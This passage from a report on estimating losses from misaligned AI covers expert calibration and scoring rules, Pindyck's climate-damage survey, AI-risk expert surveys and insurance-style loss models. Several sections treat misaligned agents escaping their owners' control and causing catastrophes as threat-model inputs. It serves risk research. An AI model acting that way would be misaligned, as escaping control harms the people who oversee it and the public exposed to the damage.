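where χ²₃ is a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Take a test of ten questions. An expert with five true values in the lower middle interval, four in the upper middle and one above the range scores 0.68. An expert with one below the range, three and two in the middle intervals and four above the range scores 0.006.

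A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can achieve good calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight, and the model can drop people with very low calibration. If our two experts have the test results above and equally narrow ranges, the combined probability is 9.9% when the better-calibrated expert said 10% and 0.2% when that expert said 0.1%. The result therefore differs by a factor of about 50 depending on which expert did better on ten test questions.

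### Do test questions identify the right experts?

For short-term questions, past accuracy helps to identify good forecasters. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather for the end of that month. The 17 superforecasters, identified in an earlier tournament, were clearly more accurate than ordinary participants under the same scoring rule. They also spent longer on the survey, a median of 135 minutes against 41 for the others, so some of their advantage may have come from effort.

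Researchers usually test the weights in Cooke's model by holding back some calibration questions and checking how well the weighted panel answers them. Weighting by performance has mostly beaten equal weights in these tests. But the held-back questions resemble the ones used to set the weights, and the question researchers actually want answered may not.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a former participant in the tournament that identified the superforecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate consistent accuracy from luck. It takes more for rare events, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 1% on 100 separate questions still has a 37% chance of seeing none of the events happen. A forecaster whose "1%" events really happen 3% of the time would see one or none in about a fifth of such tests, and so would look well calibrated. For a loss in the trillions,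 moving from 1% to 3% triples the expected loss.

A good calibration question needs an answer that the expert doesn't already know, and it should draw on the same knowledge as the target. Economists can meet these conditions fairly well with past growth rates. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) scored experts and combined their forecasts of long-run economic growth and emissions. An AI panel could forecast next year's benchmark results or the cost of reported incidents involving AI agents. But an expert could do well on all of these and still have no idea how likely a misaligned system is to cause $10 trillion of damage, because there is no past case of that size to test anyone on. Questions about earthquake or pandemic losses would at least show whether an expert's ranges are wide enough for extreme events, though not whether the expert understands AI.

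An expert's own confidence is a weak guide to their accuracy. In the cybersecurity study, panel members differed greatly in how well they seemed to judge their own uncertainty. The team measured this by comparing the width of each expert's ranges with how far their best guess was from the group average. This method treats the group average as the standard, although it could be wrong.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

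Forecasting tournaments usually pay for accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and over many questions forecasters score best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

Extinction breaks this incentive because a tournament can pay out only if humanity survives. If anyone collects a prize, the outcome is 0 and the penalty is the square of the stated probability. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% would get a penalty of 0.01 for saying so and no penalty for saying zero. Forecasters who care only about the prize should therefore say zero, whatever they believe.

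Smaller catastrophes would leave survivors who could score the forecasts, but the incentive to be accurate would still be very weak. If the true probability is 1%, reporting 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.000081, which is less than one cent on a $100 stake. Forecasters may also have to wait decades for the result. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, partly for this reason, and proposes rewarding people for predicting one another's judgments.

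The proposal builds on reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into separate groups, and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the median of the other group. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the easiest way to predict them is to research it carefully too. Karger and colleagues set this out in a model where a forecaster who submits *f* receives

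$$U = -\alpha(f-\theta)^2 - \pi(f-\bar f)^2 - C(e)$$

Here θ is the truth and *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts. The weight α measures how much the forecaster cares about being right, π is the size of the prize and *C*(*e*) is the cost of effort. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the forecaster believes and what they expect others to say. In the model, everyone's information is unbiased, so the forecaster's best guess about the others' forecasts is the same as their best guess about the truth, and they do best by reporting what they believe.

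That assumption is doubtful for misaligned AI. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and expects the other group's median to be 1%. She should report 5.5% if she cares equally about accuracy and the prize, and 1% if she cares only about the prize. Karger and colleagues recognise this danger but reply that forecasters have no reason to expect bias from people with strong records. But those records concern questions that have already resolved, and an AI researcher may well think that such forecasters systematically underestimate the chance of unprecedented events.

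Under this method, participants can also settle on lazy answers. If everyone expects everyone else to say zero, each of them scores best by saying zero. Karger and colleagues show that one participant known to work hard can prevent this, as long as all who work hard expect to reach the same conclusion. They also suggest hiding who is on which team, so that friends can't coordinate their answers.

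Researchers tested reciprocal scoring in a June 2021 experiment, using questions whose answers became known within weeks. They randomly assigned participants to Brier scoring, reciprocal scoring or no scoring, and 1,284 participants remained after exclusions. The reciprocal group had to predict the superforecasters' answers. On the median forecast, its typical accuracy was almost identical to the Brier group's (−0.52 against −0.53, where lower is better). Both groups beat the unscored group, which scored −0.34, while the superforecasters scored −0.87.

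When Karger and colleagues used all five quantiles, the reciprocal group did somewhat worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61), and the difference was statistically significant. This is the more relevant result for a loss distribution, but the measure is flawed. It sums the squared distances between each quantile and the true value, so a forecaster does best on average by giving the same number for all five rather than an honest range. The experiment therefore supports reciprocal scoring for central estimates but provides little evidence about tails.

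A second study used reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers no one can check directly. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies, such as a national mask mandate. The teams did not communicate, yet their median estimates ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. The correlation was lower for the 25% quantile (0.60) and the 75% quantile (0.74). In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their true beliefs.

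The forecasts that assumed no new policy can be compared with reported deaths. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Two underestimates in one pandemic don't discredit the method, but they show why agreement between careful groups is weak evidence of accuracy, because both groups were reading the same epidemiological models and news.

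### Pindyck's survey of climate damages

Pindyck's survey is the closest completed precedent for asking experts about losses from misaligned AI. It asked a large group of experts for the probabilities of economic damage on a common scale, then used the answers to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck distrusted the models that governments use because little theory or data supports their assumptions about how warming reduces output. So he asked about the damage itself and let the experts decide how it might come about.

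He searched for publications on climate change from the previous ten years and found about 50,000. He kept the most cited tenth in each of five research areas and emailed their 6,833 authors in the spring of 2016. About 1,000 responded, and roughly 600 gave usable answers. Removing those with the most extreme answers left 534.

For the central question, respondents gave the probabilities that climate change would reduce world output in 2066 by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% if governments took no further steps to cut emissions. They also estimated how much emissions growth would have to fall to make a loss of 20% or more very unlikely.

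Pindyck fitted several curves to the answers, including a thin-tailed gamma distribution, a lognormal and a heavy-tailed Fréchet distribution. These three fitted the group's answers about equally well, so he could not tell from the data how heavy the tail was. Under all three, the probability of losing at least 20% of output was about 26%. The expected loss in 2066 was 14% to 16% of output, and it dropped to 6% or 7% when he removed losses of 20% or more.

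Pindyck took the present value of the output that would be saved by removing those outcomes and divided it by the emissions the world would have to avoid. This gave a price of $209 to $295 per ton for the 534 respondents, depending on the curve. The US government's figure at the time was around $40. Pindyck's figure is an average over a very large cut in emissions, while the government's is the harm from one extra ton, so the two are not strictly comparable. He chose the average partly because no expert could say what one extra ton would do.

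Individual answers varied widely. The prices calculated separately for each respondent averaged $174 for economists and $316 for climate scientists. About a third of all respondents had prices between zero and $100, while a few had prices above $1,000. Every calculation used the same discount rate, so the spread came mostly from different beliefs about the damage.

He then tried removing more of the extreme answers and keeping only respondents who rated their confidence in their probabilities at 3 or more out of 5.

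| Respondents kept | Number | Social cost of carbon per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 90% of answers | 534 | $209–$295 |
| Middle 90%, more confident only | 230 | $108–$138 |
| Middle 80% of answers | 409 | $147–$243 |
| Middle 80%, more confident only | 212 | $67–$86 |

The highest figure in the table is more than four times the lowest, though all the answers come from the same survey. Pindyck declined to give a single estimate and left readers to choose one based on their own view of expertise.

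A good argument for trimming is that a probability can't fall below zero, so someone whose true belief is close to zero can err upwards much further than downwards. If 95 people in a misalignment survey correctly answer 0.1% and five misread the question and answer 20%, the mean is 1.1%, eleven times too high, and dropping the top 5% corrects it. But if those five had understood something that the others missed, trimming would delete the survey's most valuable information. The analyst can't distinguish these cases from a short questionnaire, but could by interviewing the five about their reasons.

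Pindyck had promised anonymity and had limited resources, so he could not interview anyone or ask follow-up questions. His questionnaire took about ten minutes, and he did not consider it a full expert elicitation. He suspected that people with strong views were more likely to respond, and that some of them might have exaggerated to influence policy. Other problems could have lowered the estimates. For example, some respondents may have forgotten to count deaths and social unrest as losses. He could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low overall.

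Asking experts about losses from misaligned AI would be harder than asking about losses from climate change in at least one respect. Climate change can't destroy more than 100% of a year's output, and that limit kept even Pindyck's heavy-tailed curve from producing an unlimited loss. If a survey about AI counts deaths or future generations, the limit is much higher, or there is none.

Before running the survey, Pindyck had proposed abandoning climate-economy models. Howard and Sylvan (2016) objected and instead used experts' answers to set the models' damage estimates, so that readers could still trace how emissions lead to losses. Using their approach for AI would mean asking experts about separate steps, such as how likely a misaligned system is to escape control and how much damage it could then do. Readers could see which step the experts disagreed about, but experts who thought the model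 left out the most dangerous path couldn't say so in their answers.

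## What surveys of AI experts have asked and found

No survey of AI experts seems to have estimated the damage from misalignment in the way Pindyck's survey did for climate change. The closest is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts divided probability among five sizes of harm. Most other surveys have asked for the probability of a single catastrophe, usually human extinction or something comparable. One panel has forecast losses in dollars, but those losses were from cybercrime.

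### Five levels of harm in the Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, a team based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed experts in three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The team invited some, colleagues nominated others, and some volunteered. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company.

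The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For misalignment, 125 said they had the relevant expertise. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years. Experts answered by dividing 100 points among five levels, once assuming no new AI-specific precautions and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

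| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
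| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The full scale covers ten kinds of harm. If an outcome's level varied between kinds, experts had to use the highest. A permanent world dictatorship that killed nobody and cost nothing would therefore count as catastrophic.

For misalignment, the top level received about 17 of the 100 points on average without new precautions and 9 with them. A chart in the study shows the split over the other four levels, and the raw data are public.

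Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). False information ranked fifth, with a mean of 3.44 and a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. Misalignment had a higher chance of catastrophe but ranked below the top five, so experts must have placed the rest of its points somewhat lower on the scale than they did for false information.

A mean severity level is a poor substitute for a mean loss because each level covers losses at least a hundred times larger than the level below. Suppose one expert gives 50 points to negligible harm and 50 to catastrophic harm, while another gives all 100 to substantial harm. Both have a mean severity of 3. If they were measuring harm in money, the first expects a loss of at least $50 billion and the second expects no more than $100 million.

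Before the third round, the team used a language model to summarize the comments on misalignment and showed the experts the summary. One expert thought that by 2030 the most advanced models could complete engineering tasks lasting 40 to 80 hours, which would allow sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another warned that many misaligned agents could together cost billions without any single catastrophe. Others thought the whole category implausible, arguing that current AI has no goals of its own.

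### What the open top level leaves undecided

The catastrophic level has no upper limit, so the 17% for misalignment doesn't imply a particular expected loss, which also depends on the average loss within that level.

| Average loss in the top level | Contribution of 17% to the expected loss |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | $17 billion |
| $1 trillion | $170 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
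| $100 trillion | $17 trillion |

The other 83 points would add only $8.3 billion to the estimate even if every one of them stood for a loss of $10 billion, the most that the severe level allows. Asking the experts one more question about the top level would therefore narrow the estimate much more than learning exactly how they divided those points. The benefit of pragmatic precautions is just as uncertain, because it comes from moving 8 points out of the top level, which has no upper limit.

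The gap in the scale between $10 billion and $100 billion arose during testing. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but some of the six experts who tried out the draft while thinking aloud objected that this was too low, since estimates of the damage from cybercrime already exceeded it. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion and decided that adding a sixth level to fill the gap would make the survey too demanding. As a result, an expert who sees a 10% chance of a $50 billion loss has to round it down to severe or up to catastrophic. The expected loss is $5 billion, but an analyst would count at most $1 billion in the first case and at least $10 billion in the second.

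Even the $17 billion is not a firm minimum in dollars. An expert could have given points to the top level while imagining total surveillance, which is on the scale and need not cause any financial loss. Other experts may have been thinking of a million deaths, whose value in dollars depends on the amount assigned to each life.

It is also unclear whether the experts had in mind the worst single event or the total over five years. One expert estimated that discrimination by AI systems would cause at least $20 billion of harm annually. That is well below the catastrophic threshold in any single year, but over five years it adds up to at least $100 billion, which reaches it. Another asked whether harm meant all the damage connected with AI or only the extra damage compared with a world without it. Both comments were about other risks, but the survey used the same wording for misalignment.

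The experts' individual answers differed widely. For dangerous capabilities, their mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, so a larger panel would narrow it even if the experts disagreed just as much. About 120 experts were eligible to answer, and an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points between them, which is larger than the mean. Some experts probably answered close to zero and others above 50%.

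The averages may be too high. Even assuming pragmatic precautions, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, including exposure to toxic content and unequal performance across groups. A respondent with no firm opinion who spreads the points evenly over the five levels gives 20% to catastrophe, so the scale itself may account for part of that 5%. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own specialities. They describe the averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

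### Thresholds and dollars from a forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability of several kinds of harm.

The lowest threshold was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

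That is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study, whose panel gave about 17% to catastrophe by 2030 from misalignment alone and 21% or more to each of two other risks. The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is a million rather than 50, and its threshold for financial loss is the same $100 billion, so its panel should have given the lower probability if the two groups held similar views. Part of the gap may come from harms such as lost privacy, which count only in the Delphi study, and from losses that build up over several events. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few high answers can raise, while the forecasting figures are medians. These differences could explain much of the gap, but the two groups may also disagree.

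Forecasters most often expected the event to come from a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. An infrastructure error could result from misalignment or an ordinary mistake, and a cyberattack could result from misuse. The 62% is therefore not a probability of misalignment, and deriving one would require knowing how much of it each forecaster attributed to misalignment.

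The panel also considered an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered separately for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
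| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute says rapid progress would raise the risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought fast progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one reached this size.

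Even these small probabilities imply many expected deaths. With rapid progress, a 1% chance of at least 800 million deaths adds at least 8 million expected deaths by 2030, worth $80 trillion at $10 million each. With slow progress, a 0.08% chance adds at least 640,000, worth $6.4 trillion. Both amounts exceed the $1.7 trillion expected loss from a 17% chance of a catastrophe in the Delphi study, if that catastrophe costs $10 trillion. Measuring the threshold in deaths rather than dollars also has the advantage of a clear upper limit. If only people now alive count, the worst outcome is about eight billion deaths, ten times the threshold.

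To get a single figure for 2030, an analyst would need to weight the two scenarios, and any others in between, by how likely they are. An earlier LEAP report gave a figure of 23% for rapid progress, which is not a probability, although the original wording made it look like one. The institute corrected that wording after criticism, according to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, and that 23% of the panel would misjudge it, would give the same answer.

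The dollar forecasts were for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. With slow AI progress, the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. With rapid progress, the forecasts rise to $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion, including a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in 2031.

A lognormal curve fitted to the 50% and 75% quantiles of the rapid-progress forecast for 2031 has a mean of about $76 billion, only 9% above the median, and gives a 1% chance of losses above roughly $190 billion. Most of the expected loss comes from ordinary years, so a mistake about the worst 1% would not change it much. This approach works for cybercrime because it consists of many separate frauds and thefts, with past totals to extrapolate from. The $24 billion gap between the two forecasts for 2031 is not an estimate of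 harm from misalignment, because respondents mostly expected criminals to misuse AI for deepfakes and personalised deception.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, beginning in 2016. The latest is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers answered in December 2024 and the results came out in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio's article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

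The main question on risk, in the 2023 wording quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), is how likely AI is to cause human extinction or some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. It doesn't specify a date or an amount of loss. In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

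The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points, and rounding may explain much of the difference. Few people answer 7% or 8%, so the median tends to stay at one round number and then jump to the next. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If a few dozen of that 51% had answered 5%, the pooled median would have fallen below 10%. The mean is the better guide to how far opinion moved between the two surveys, though different people answered each time.

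The most worried quarter of researchers, the 26% who answered 25% or more, account for between 7 and 16 percentage points of the pooled mean of 18.2%. The lower figure assumes that everyone else answered as high as possible, just under 10% for the lower half of the sample and just under 25% for the group in between, which would contribute about 11 points. The higher figure assumes that everyone else answered as low as possible.

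A researcher's answer of 10% could imply almost any expected loss, because it combines extinction with permanent loss of control. If the whole 10% is for extinction, eight billion deaths at $10 million each give an expected loss of $8 quadrillion, although the usual value of a statistical life is unreliable for a risk that large. If it is all for a permanent loss of control in which people live comfortably, counting deaths gives an expected loss of zero. The question also includes extinction from any use of AI, such as a war fought with AI weapons, and leaves out every smaller disaster. The answer can't be converted into an annual loss either, because the period it covers is unclear. Over the rest of this century, 10% works out at about 0.14% a year at a constant rate, but a respondent may have been thinking of the next ten years.

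Researchers have also brought forward their forecasts of when such AI might arrive. AI Impacts asks when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the earlier surveys, so a change of wording can't explain the 12-year shift between 2022 and 2023. When expected loss is calculated over a fixed period, earlier arrival adds years of exposure, even if nobody changes their mind about how dangerous the technology is.

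But when AI Impacts asked in the latest survey when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. That is 56 years later than the date for machines that can do every task more cheaply than a person, even though such machines should also be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts could not fully explain the difference. The two questions would give an analyst very different probabilities that transformative AI arrives by 2050.

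### Earlier forecasts

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reported one of the first surveys to ask experts about both the arrival of advanced AI and its risks. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, which Grace and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, was much larger, with 2,778 respondents. They also checked who had chosen to respond and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but worried people within each group may still have been more willing to answer.

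In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appeared in 2023, participants made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Saeri and colleagues cite its estimate of roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. For a catastrophe by 2030, they report forecasts between 0.01% and 0.35% from this tournament and a later project on disagreements about AI risk. These figures are far below the Delphi panel's, but the forecasters were considering around 800 million deaths instead of one million. An expert could give 9% to the smaller catastrophe and 0.1% to the larger one without contradiction, if they believed that nearly all catastrophes above the lower threshold stay below the higher one. Two such estimates from the same person would help describe the shape of the loss distribution, but these come from different people.

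Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. In the LEAP panel, however, the median superforecaster gave the smaller event a higher probability (70%) than the median expert did (62%). Superforecasters' scepticism about extinction does not seem to extend to AI disasters in general.

### Smaller polls from 2026

The technology news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people between 1 and 9 October 2026, who had all published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30.4% found it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. These answers can't be used in a loss calculation, because "somewhat plausible" could mean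 2% to one person and 40% to another. Respondents also didn't have to say how large a major risk was.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité* reports that more than four in ten of the 103 respondents put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more. Asked for the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose economic and political effects, while fewer chose misalignment than either. Many of those who gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance may therefore not have been thinking of misalignment, and assigning the whole 10% to it would overstate what they believe. A share near 40% would have a margin of error of almost ten points in a random sample of this size, and this sample was probably not random.

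The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the likelihood of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave between 60% and 80%, while others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak. A third group declined to give a number because they thought too little was known. Surveys that report only a mean or median leave such people out. If those who decline are mostly the ones who doubt that anyone can know, readers of the published average will think the profession is more confident than it is.

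Who answers can affect the results even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed an audience at Harvard using a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the difference largely to people interested in the topic choosing to attend, though the altered wording, the answer bands and the two-year gap may have contributed.

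*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates of this risk from 241 language models made by 33 developers. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. But the models probably learned from published surveys of those experts, and developers' training choices may also have shaped the answers. Adding the models to an expert panel would partly count those surveys twice, and the models' agreement with one another is not evidence that they are right. The same caution applies to the loss parameters that Pinter obtained from four language models.

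### Trying to join the answers into one curve

None of these surveys asked for a distribution of losses from misalignment, so an analyst would have to try to assemble one from the probabilities they collected. The Delphi study and the LEAP panel each have a question that ends around 2030 and has a threshold that can be read as a number of deaths. Together, the answers suggest about a 17% chance of more than a million deaths and, depending on how fast AI progresses, a 0.08% to 1% chance of more than 800 million.

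With rapid progress, if every death toll is at the bottom of its range, the 16% between the two thresholds contributes 160,000 expected deaths and the top 1% contributes 8 million. If every toll is at the top, the contributions are 128 million and 80 million. Expected deaths are therefore between about 8 million and 208 million. With slow progress, the same calculation gives between 0.8 million and 142 million.

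These figures are unsuitable as estimates because the 17% is a mean for misalignment that includes disasters that kill no one, while the other probabilities are medians for AI-related catastrophes from any cause. The two panels also had different members and made different assumptions about progress. But the calculation is a rough guide to what a better survey should ask. With slow progress, over 95% of the gap between the lowest and highest figures comes from disasters that kill between a million and 800 million people, and none of these surveys set a threshold in that range. If organisers also asked the same experts about 10 million and 100 million deaths, and specified misalignment as the cause, these two extra questions would narrow the range considerably.

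## Building loss estimates from scenarios and models

An analyst can split the loss from a misaligned system into parts, ask experts about each part separately and combine their answers by calculation. No expert then has to understand every step between the system and the damage it does, as they would to answer a question about the death toll. For example, a machine-learning researcher could estimate how often AI agents escape their owners' control, an engineer how often such an agent could then shut down a power grid, and an economist what a week without power would cost.

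### How many events, and what each one costs

The simplest split, into the number of damaging events and the loss from each, is the insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues use, known as a compound Poisson model. If *N* events happen in a period and event *i* costs *Z*ᵢ, the total loss is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i$$

The model assumes that events arrive independently at a constant average rate and that their number does not affect their size. If λ is the average number of events in the period, then

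$$E[L] = \lambda \times E[Z]$$

Suppose experts expect misaligned AI agents to cause a serious incident every two years on average. Suppose they also think nine in ten incidents would cost $1 billion and one in ten would cost $100 billion. The mean cost per incident is then $10.9 billion. With an average of 2.5 incidents over five years, the expected loss is $27.25 billion.

The formula gives only the average, so analysts use simulation to estimate the rest of the distribution. A computer randomly draws how many incidents occur in one five-year period, draws a loss for each incident and adds up the losses. It repeats this thousands of times. Five periods from such a run might look like this.

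| Simulated period | Incidents | Loss from each ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1, 100, 1 | 102 |
| 5 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |

In a very long simulation, about 8% of periods have no incident and 22% have at least one that costs $100 billion. The median total is $3 billion, a ninth of the mean.

A simulation run can easily be too short. Suppose one incident in 10,000 costs $100 trillion. Such incidents add $25 billion to the expected loss, nearly doubling it, but a run of 1,000 periods has a 78% chance of containing none. The analyst would then report about half the true figure, and nothing in the output would suggest a problem. A much longer run would help, as would a separate calculation for the rarest events.

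### Stories for underwriters to price

To use the formula, someone has to know what could go wrong and what it would cost. Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure they call dark speculation. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have not happened. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely each catastrophe is and how much it would cost.

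They take the idea from a "data call" that the US Treasury runs under its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, in which it sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres to the northeast. The description includes the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the boundaries of the contaminated area. Insurers must estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and the medical costs of workers inside the area. This detail lets an insurer look up which of its policies the attack would affect.

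In the terrorism data call, insurers estimate what the attack would cost, but not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both. For misaligned AI, the probability is likely to be harder to estimate than the cost, and the terrorism exercise gives insurers no practice at estimating it.

In each round, an agency, which could be a government office, a non-profit or an insurance firm, produces one story and sends it to the underwriters. It combines their answers with the record of real events, then publishes the story and the new estimate. Each round adds a catastrophe that nobody had thought of to those that someone has imagined. If it later happens, it joins the catastrophes on record.

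For catastrophes on record, the estimated frequency is the number of events divided by the years of observation, and the estimated severity is their average loss. For imagined catastrophes, the underwriters supply both numbers. The expected annual loss is

$$\hat\lambda_O\,\hat\xi_O + \hat\lambda_I\,\hat\xi_I$$

where λ̂ is a frequency, ξ̂ is a mean loss, and *O* and *I* stand for observed and imagined. Carpenter and colleagues name this the process-knowable risk estimate. It has no term for catastrophes that nobody has imagined, so in practice they count as zero.

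Suppose that misaligned agents have caused four incidents in two years at an average cost of $50 million, which comes to $0.1 billion a year. Underwriters have also priced two scenarios. The first has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion, and the second has a 0.1% chance and would cost $1 trillion. Together the scenarios add an expected $1.1 billion a year, for a total of $1.2 billion.

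The formula gives this result only if the mean loss weights each scenario by its frequency. A plain average of the two losses is about $500 billion, and multiplying it by the combined frequency of 10.1% gives $51 billion, 46 times the correct figure. The scenarios with the largest losses will usually be among the rarest, so using a plain average tends to inflate the estimate.

Carpenter and colleagues compare their procedure with that of an analyst who commissions no stories but might still think of some of the catastrophes. If this analyst has a 20% chance of thinking of each one, the estimate will on average include $0.22 billion of the $1.1 billion, a shortfall of $0.88 billion. But the comparison assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If they overestimate every story threefold, they report $3.3 billion, which is $2.2 billion too high and a bigger error than the analyst's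 shortfall.

The writers and underwriters therefore have to stay independent. A team that has spent weeks on a story about the end of the world may come to believe in it, but underwriters who had no part in writing it can still put its probability close to zero. If the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, the separation achieves little. Carpenter and colleagues show that one overpriced story could then push the total above the level at which a regulator would ban a system, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other stories to dilute it.

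Detail can also mislead, because people tend to find a story more convincing as it gains detail, although each added detail makes it less probable. A bomb on one corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. is far less likely than a bomb somewhere in the United States that year. If underwriters price the exact story, they will give it almost no probability, and the agency would need thousands of stories to cover the risk. If they price the whole family of similar attacks instead, the agency has to make sure the families don't overlap, or it will count some losses twice.

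Nobody seems to have used this procedure to publish a probability and a loss for an AI scenario. Carpenter and colleagues sketch a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway, but they give no probability or loss for it, and it involves misuse rather than misalignment. In August, *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) called for the federal government to run the terrorism exercise for the most severe AI risks. An exercise that asked insurers only about their own policies, as the data call does, would measure insured losses and leave out most of the harm from a permanent loss of control.

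### A trial on cybercrime

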